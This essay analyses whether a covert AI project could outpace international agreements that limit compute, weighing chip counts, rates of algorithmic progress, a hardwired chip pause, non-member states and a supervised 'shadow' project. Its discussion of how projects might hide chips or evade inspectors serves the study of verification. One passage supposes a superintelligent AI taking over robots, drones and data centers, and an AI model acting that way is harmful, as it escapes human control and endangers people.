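A member of the AI Futures Project argued that compute drives AI progress and that a covert project would have very little of it. In the branch with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, so the open projects together have about 200 times as much research compute as the covert project.

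One critic found the result hard to believe. By the critic's reading, the covert project in that branch reaches superintelligence in about 2044. Without a deal, the race would have reached it about a year after Plan A's monitoring was due to start in 2030. The critic questioned why a hidden project would need 14 years to do one year of work, especially when Plan A would have companies publish almost all their research.

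A formula much simpler than the group's model shows what the claim requires. Let *W* be the time the open projects would have needed to finish the work, *C* their compute, and *c* the covert project's. Then

*D = W × (C/c)ᵃ*

where *a* measures how strongly the speed of research depends on compute. If *a* is 1, halving the compute doubles the time, and a project with 200 times less would need 200 years to do one year of work. If *a* is one half, it would need about 14 years, which happens to match the branch. If *a* is one third, it would need less than six.

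The estimate also depends on the other inputs. With *a* at one half and 1.5 million hidden chips instead of 500,000, the time drops to about eight years. The open chips would also be split among several competing companies. If the leading company had a quarter of them, or 25 million, a covert project with 500,000 chips could do a year of the leader's work in about seven years. Estimates of more than a decade are therefore plausible, but modest changes to the assumptions bring them below ten years.

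Starting the deal earlier would leave a covert project with more work to do. If the open projects were three years from superintelligence instead of one, a covert project with 500,000 chips would need about 42 years to reach it, by the same formula. A member of the AI Futures Project considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI systems can already do the work of programmers, but thinks starting a year before that point looks "very good".

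*AI Breakout Time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, argues that moving from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous capabilities should be quicker than moving from 60 to 80, because existing models help researchers build the next ones. A developer who secretly breaks a limit set just below the dangerous level would therefore have less progress left to make, and better models to help, than one who breaks a lower limit.

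Another version of the claim could be supported by a less thorough search. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips "couldn't keep pace" with the transparent projects. This would mainly reassure governments worried about losing a military lead, because a project can be far behind and still build a dangerous superintelligence.

### What 100,000 chips can do in a year

A worked example makes the hardware easier to judge. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its usual training precision, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40 percent of that. For 100,000 chips running for a year, the total is

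*100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP*

The table compares this total with several training runs and with the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement. The GPT-4 estimate comes from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, which also includes a fictional model called Agent-0. The Llama 3 figure is calculated the same way, using the 54-day period for which Meta reported hardware faults while training on 16,384 chips.

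| Training run or limit | FLOP | Number that 100,000 H100s could do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 2,600 |
| MIRI's proposed limit | 10²⁴ | About 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | About 300 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 60 |
| Llama 3, 54 days | About 3 × 10²⁵ | About 40 |
| Agent-0 (fictional) | 10²⁷ | About 1 |

A hidden cluster of this size could easily repeat the well-known training runs of a few years ago. It would still be small by the standards of late 2026, when Colossus 2 had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, roughly 15 times that of the hidden cluster.

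Developers also use compute for work other than the final training run. They train many smaller models to test ideas, abandon some large runs, and generate data. If a covert project spent half its year on experiments, it would have about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP left to train its main model.

### How much algorithms could add

The table shows how many H100s a project would need in later years to match what 100,000 could do in the first year, for three rates of algorithmic progress.

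| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 410 | 13 | Fewer than 1 |
| 8 | 15 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. These could match the 100,000 chips after about eight years at the threefold rate, five at the sixfold rate and two at the sixtyfold rate.

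The threefold figure is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That range equals a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement per year, so a sixfold rate is slightly above it.

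The sixtyfold figure comes from the title of a December 2025 post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress means repeating what somebody else has already done. This can take far fewer resources than doing it first, because a follower knows which methods worked and can sometimes train on the answers of the leader's models. A hidden project could benefit from this until it matched the best open systems, but after that it would have to find out for itself which methods work.

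Small projects also appear to benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements made since 2012 and found that much of the gain came from methods that help more as compute grows, especially the switch to transformers. Progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. A method that cuts the computation needed on a giant cluster by 90 percent might therefore cut it very little on 16 chips.

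Sixteen H100 chips also have limited memory, with 80 gigabytes each and 1,280 in total. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter, which limits the model to about 80 billion parameters unless the developers keep moving data to slower storage. The table may thus overstate the danger from tiny clusters. Its warning applies better to clusters of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which could hold much larger models and still be easy to hide.

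The MIRI researcher hopes that the number of hidden chips will fall over time as they wear out. But if each year 9 percent of the chips failed and algorithms became three times as efficient, the surviving chips could still accomplish about 2.7 times as much as the year before. At that failure rate, wear would reduce what the hidden chips could accomplish only if algorithmic efficiency improved by less than 10 percent a year.

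Limits on chips may do little to stop the search for better algorithms. In early research that MIRI cites, about two thirds of algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two thirds also used less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments, which 16 H100s could supply in about 18 days. The researcher concludes that MIRI's chip controls alone would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation. This estimate counts every innovation equally, but the ones that needed more compute may have mattered more.

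Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so developers still need big tests. MIRI's proposed agreement would require owners to report training runs above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips and show the code to inspectors, who would compare it with a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would suggest forbidden research. A covert project could avoid this check only by testing on its own hidden chips, which would use up some of its limited compute.

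MIRI would therefore restrict research directly. *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers distributed training, training methods designed for consumer hardware, and research that makes frontier models more capable or efficient. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the same site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are, so preventing superintelligence for decades would mean stopping AI research and development almost entirely. They call their proposals first drafts, and the MIRI researcher admits that the team has not yet precisely defined the research it wants to restrict.

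### Published ideas and automated researchers

Plan A would have companies publish their research, so that nobody could keep a dangerous breakthrough to themselves or secretly train a model to serve one government. A covert project could use the published research too. To limit that benefit, the participating governments would deliberately slow the improvement of algorithms and get most of their AI progress from building more data centers, which a covert project would lack.

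The AI Futures Project also expects some improvements to spread slowly. Huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and software designed around one type of chip are harder to copy than a new architecture or a better way of adjusting parameters, which are easy to describe in a paper.

Critics think this underestimates what a hidden team could do. The team could rediscover methods that others had agreed not to pursue, or use newly published techniques to improve models that anyone can already download. One critic used an estimate that running a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, but if it is right, 1.5 million hidden H100s would already have enough computing power to run 1.5 million human-level minds, and the team would lack only the algorithms.

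Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that people playing with small models and publishing their results will eventually find a new approach to AI. He thinks that once they have developed it, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. The AI Futures Project considers such a discovery by a small laboratory much less likely. Many past improvements started in small experiments but helped mainly at large scale, which gives some support to both positions.

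A covert project might also use its chips to run thousands of artificial researchers, but those chips couldn't train a better model at the same time. Under Plan A, the most advanced models would stay in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, according to *Introducing Plan A*. If that security held, a covert project would have to start from older models or train its own artificial researchers. Stealing a recent model could let the project skip years of work.

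How quickly new algorithms reach a covert project may matter more than how many chips a state hides. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the project got the full benefit, its compute would do about 59,000 times as much after ten years, far more than the 200-fold shortage in the scenario. At 1.5-fold a year, the gain would be only about 58 times. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade therefore depends heavily on governments slowing algorithmic progress, which they have never tried to do.

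### If everyone else dismantled their chips

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* argues for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, rather than monitoring computing capacity. It presents this as a way to avoid choosing between a government that watches everybody and a world where terrorists can build biological weapons with AI.

A critic of Plan A made a similar proposal, in which the United States, China and their allies would destroy a large part of the existing stock of chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, then disperse the teams that know how to build them. Nobody could then restart the race quickly if the agreement collapsed. Plan A would instead add enormous numbers of chips, which governments could redirect to dangerous research if the rules broke down.

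A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a covert project might matter more if everyone else had given up advanced computing. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips would be far behind open projects and gain little military advantage, but without those competitors it might be ahead of the whole world. By 2040 it might have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to resume development were still unresolved.

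The critic thinks a covert project would matter less. Governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would probably be too frightened to cheat. If one did cheat, spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of discovering the project, and other countries would then bomb it. The critic also believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and that a hidden project would struggle to replace them.

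They also disagree about what happens after a covert project succeeds. The critic argues that in a world with little computing and few robots, even a very capable AI would need to build factories before it could win a war, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, it might be able to take over millions of robots, armed drones and powerful data centers. The argument is convincing for an AI that needs an industrial base to be dangerous, but much weaker for one that could cause a catastrophe with a pathogen or equipment made in secret.

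Fear may not stop governments from cheating either. Another participant in the discussion argued that two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when cheating would benefit them. The AI Futures Project has modeled such situations, but its member said the comparison was not obvious either way.

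If governments dismantled chips soon, there would at least be fewer to hide. Plan A's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents if the world stock is 20 million, and ten times that if the stock is 200 million. But a government that has already hidden its chips loses nothing when everyone else destroys theirs, so a thorough initial search would have to come before any dismantling.

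Another suggestion is to restrict the supply of chips severely but let research on algorithms continue. One supporter thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances, but it would do so only if the scarcity of chips slowed research a great deal. If algorithms still improved threefold each year, each remaining chip would be about 14 million times as useful after 15 years.

### A pause built into new chips

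In October 2026, a group of researchers proposed a less drastic change to chip factories. Three of its members, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described this "hardwired pause" in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but could keep making chips that run approved models quickly. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available.

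The clearest example of such a chip has the design and parameters of one approved model built into its circuits, so its owner can use that model but can't practically train a new one on the chip. Chips like this already exist, but few companies want them today because a better model soon makes them obsolete. They would be more attractive if nobody were training new frontier models.

Inspectors would no longer have to determine whether these chips were training or running a model, which is difficult to do with monitoring equipment at known data centers. Instead, they would have to check the circuit designs and make sure that factories used only approved ones. As with any inference, the model's answers could still be used as training data for a hidden cluster.

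The Berkeley professors think chip production can be controlled because of its supply chain. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. High-purity quartz and refined rare earths also come from few places. Governments could set up internationally supervised "scientific preserves" for researchers who still needed training chips, and all work there would be declared.

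They claim that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. They concede that it may be impossible to detect a small model trained on one computer. But they say that a project going significantly beyond current frontier models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that its owner would have to keep persuading the world during that time that the chips were doing something else.

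That claim describes the number of chips needed now. If 300,000 would be enough today, a threefold annual improvement in efficiency would reduce the requirement to about five after ten years. The task would still need at least 10,000 chips by then only if efficiency improved by no more than about 40 percent a year. The pause itself might slow progress that much, because researchers would lose the large training runs on which they test their ideas, but nothing about the chips guarantees it.

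Old chips are the other weakness. The professors accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a complete enough census of existing training chips, and that inspectors would have to watch chip factories closely. They also warn that companies with approved models could become monopolies. They argue that cooperation could last because the United States and China would be playing a repeated game, in which a government that cheats for an immediate gain may lose much more when the agreement collapses. This argument is less persuasive if a government expects superintelligence to let it escape those later losses.

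### States and groups outside an agreement

A state that never joins an agreement does not have to admit inspectors, so it need not hide its work from them. It could still cause the agreement to fail. The MIRI Technical Governance Team (November 2025) worries that members might secretly move research to such a country, and that the country would attract researchers who wanted to continue their work. Even a few leading specialists who moved there could contribute disproportionately to its program.

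MIRI would rely mainly on denying chips to countries outside the coalition. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, an outside country would find it almost impossible to make the most advanced chips itself. Members would also have to check who used their data centers remotely, since a country without chips can rent them. Countries that already own large numbers of chips would need to join at the start.

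Outsiders could respond by improving their algorithms. MIRI acknowledges that in the extreme case this could cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects it to take a state with few chips many years. That estimate is reasonable if researchers need large experiments to make progress, but less so if the two thirds of innovations that need only small experiments are also the most useful.

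The coalition would offer members supervised computing for beneficial uses and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. It could ban imports of AI services from non-members and stop citizens of member states from funding, teaching or assisting forbidden research anywhere. If a state still moved toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralize its large clusters.

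MIRI compares this with the pressure on Iran and North Korea over nuclear weapons, but the comparison is only partly encouraging. Sanctions did not prevent North Korea from building a bomb, and attacks on Iran left inspectors knowing less about its uranium. A government that feared an attack might hurry to finish its project first. Other countries might abandon the agreement and race if they doubted they could stop that government.

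A reader of MIRI's post asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from running a superintelligence project. Cartels have money, experience with unusual technology and a record of surviving government campaigns against them. The reader thought cartels could buy chips that no longer had a legal use and recruit researchers whose work had become illegal.

The MIRI researcher called this a "non-trivial problem". Under the proposed agreement, owners could still run existing models on their chips under supervision, so chips would keep a legal market and fewer would be sold illegally. Governments would restrict smuggling, and relatively few people know how to do frontier work. These obstacles should work while a project needs 100,000 chips. If the number needed fell threefold each year, it would reach 1,000 in a little over four years, and many more groups could then afford to try.

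### A supervised project for comparison

A long halt to all frontier research would leave governments with little idea of what a hidden project could achieve. Under Plan A, they could see what open projects achieved with far more chips. Under a halt, they would lose that comparison, and their estimates of a hidden project's progress would become less certain every year.

International authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project, giving it only as many chips as they thought a covert project could have, and watch how far it got. This would replace some of the guesses about *D(s)* with measurements. If the project reached a worrying level sooner than expected, governments could lower the permitted number of chips or search harder for smaller clusters.

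The authorities would have to decide how many chips to give the supervised project, and MIRI's own guess covers a fiftyfold range. A supervised project with 10,000 chips would be falsely reassuring if a hidden rival had 500,000, but one with 500,000 could itself become the most dangerous AI project in the world. The hidden team might also have better ideas than the supervised one, so several independent supervised teams would give a better sense of the range of possible results than one.

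Building the system would still be dangerous under supervision. The MIRI researcher sometimes sees the idea as proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", and sometimes as ordinary security testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own defenses. The researcher takes no firm position, but points out that if supervisors could reliably keep such development safe, the world might not need a halt.

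The supervised project could stop well below the point where danger is expected and measure how quickly it was improving. That would be safer, but it would require extrapolating the remaining progress, and automated research could make later stages much faster than earlier ones. The project's discoveries would also have to be kept strictly secret, because a leaked method would help any covert project.
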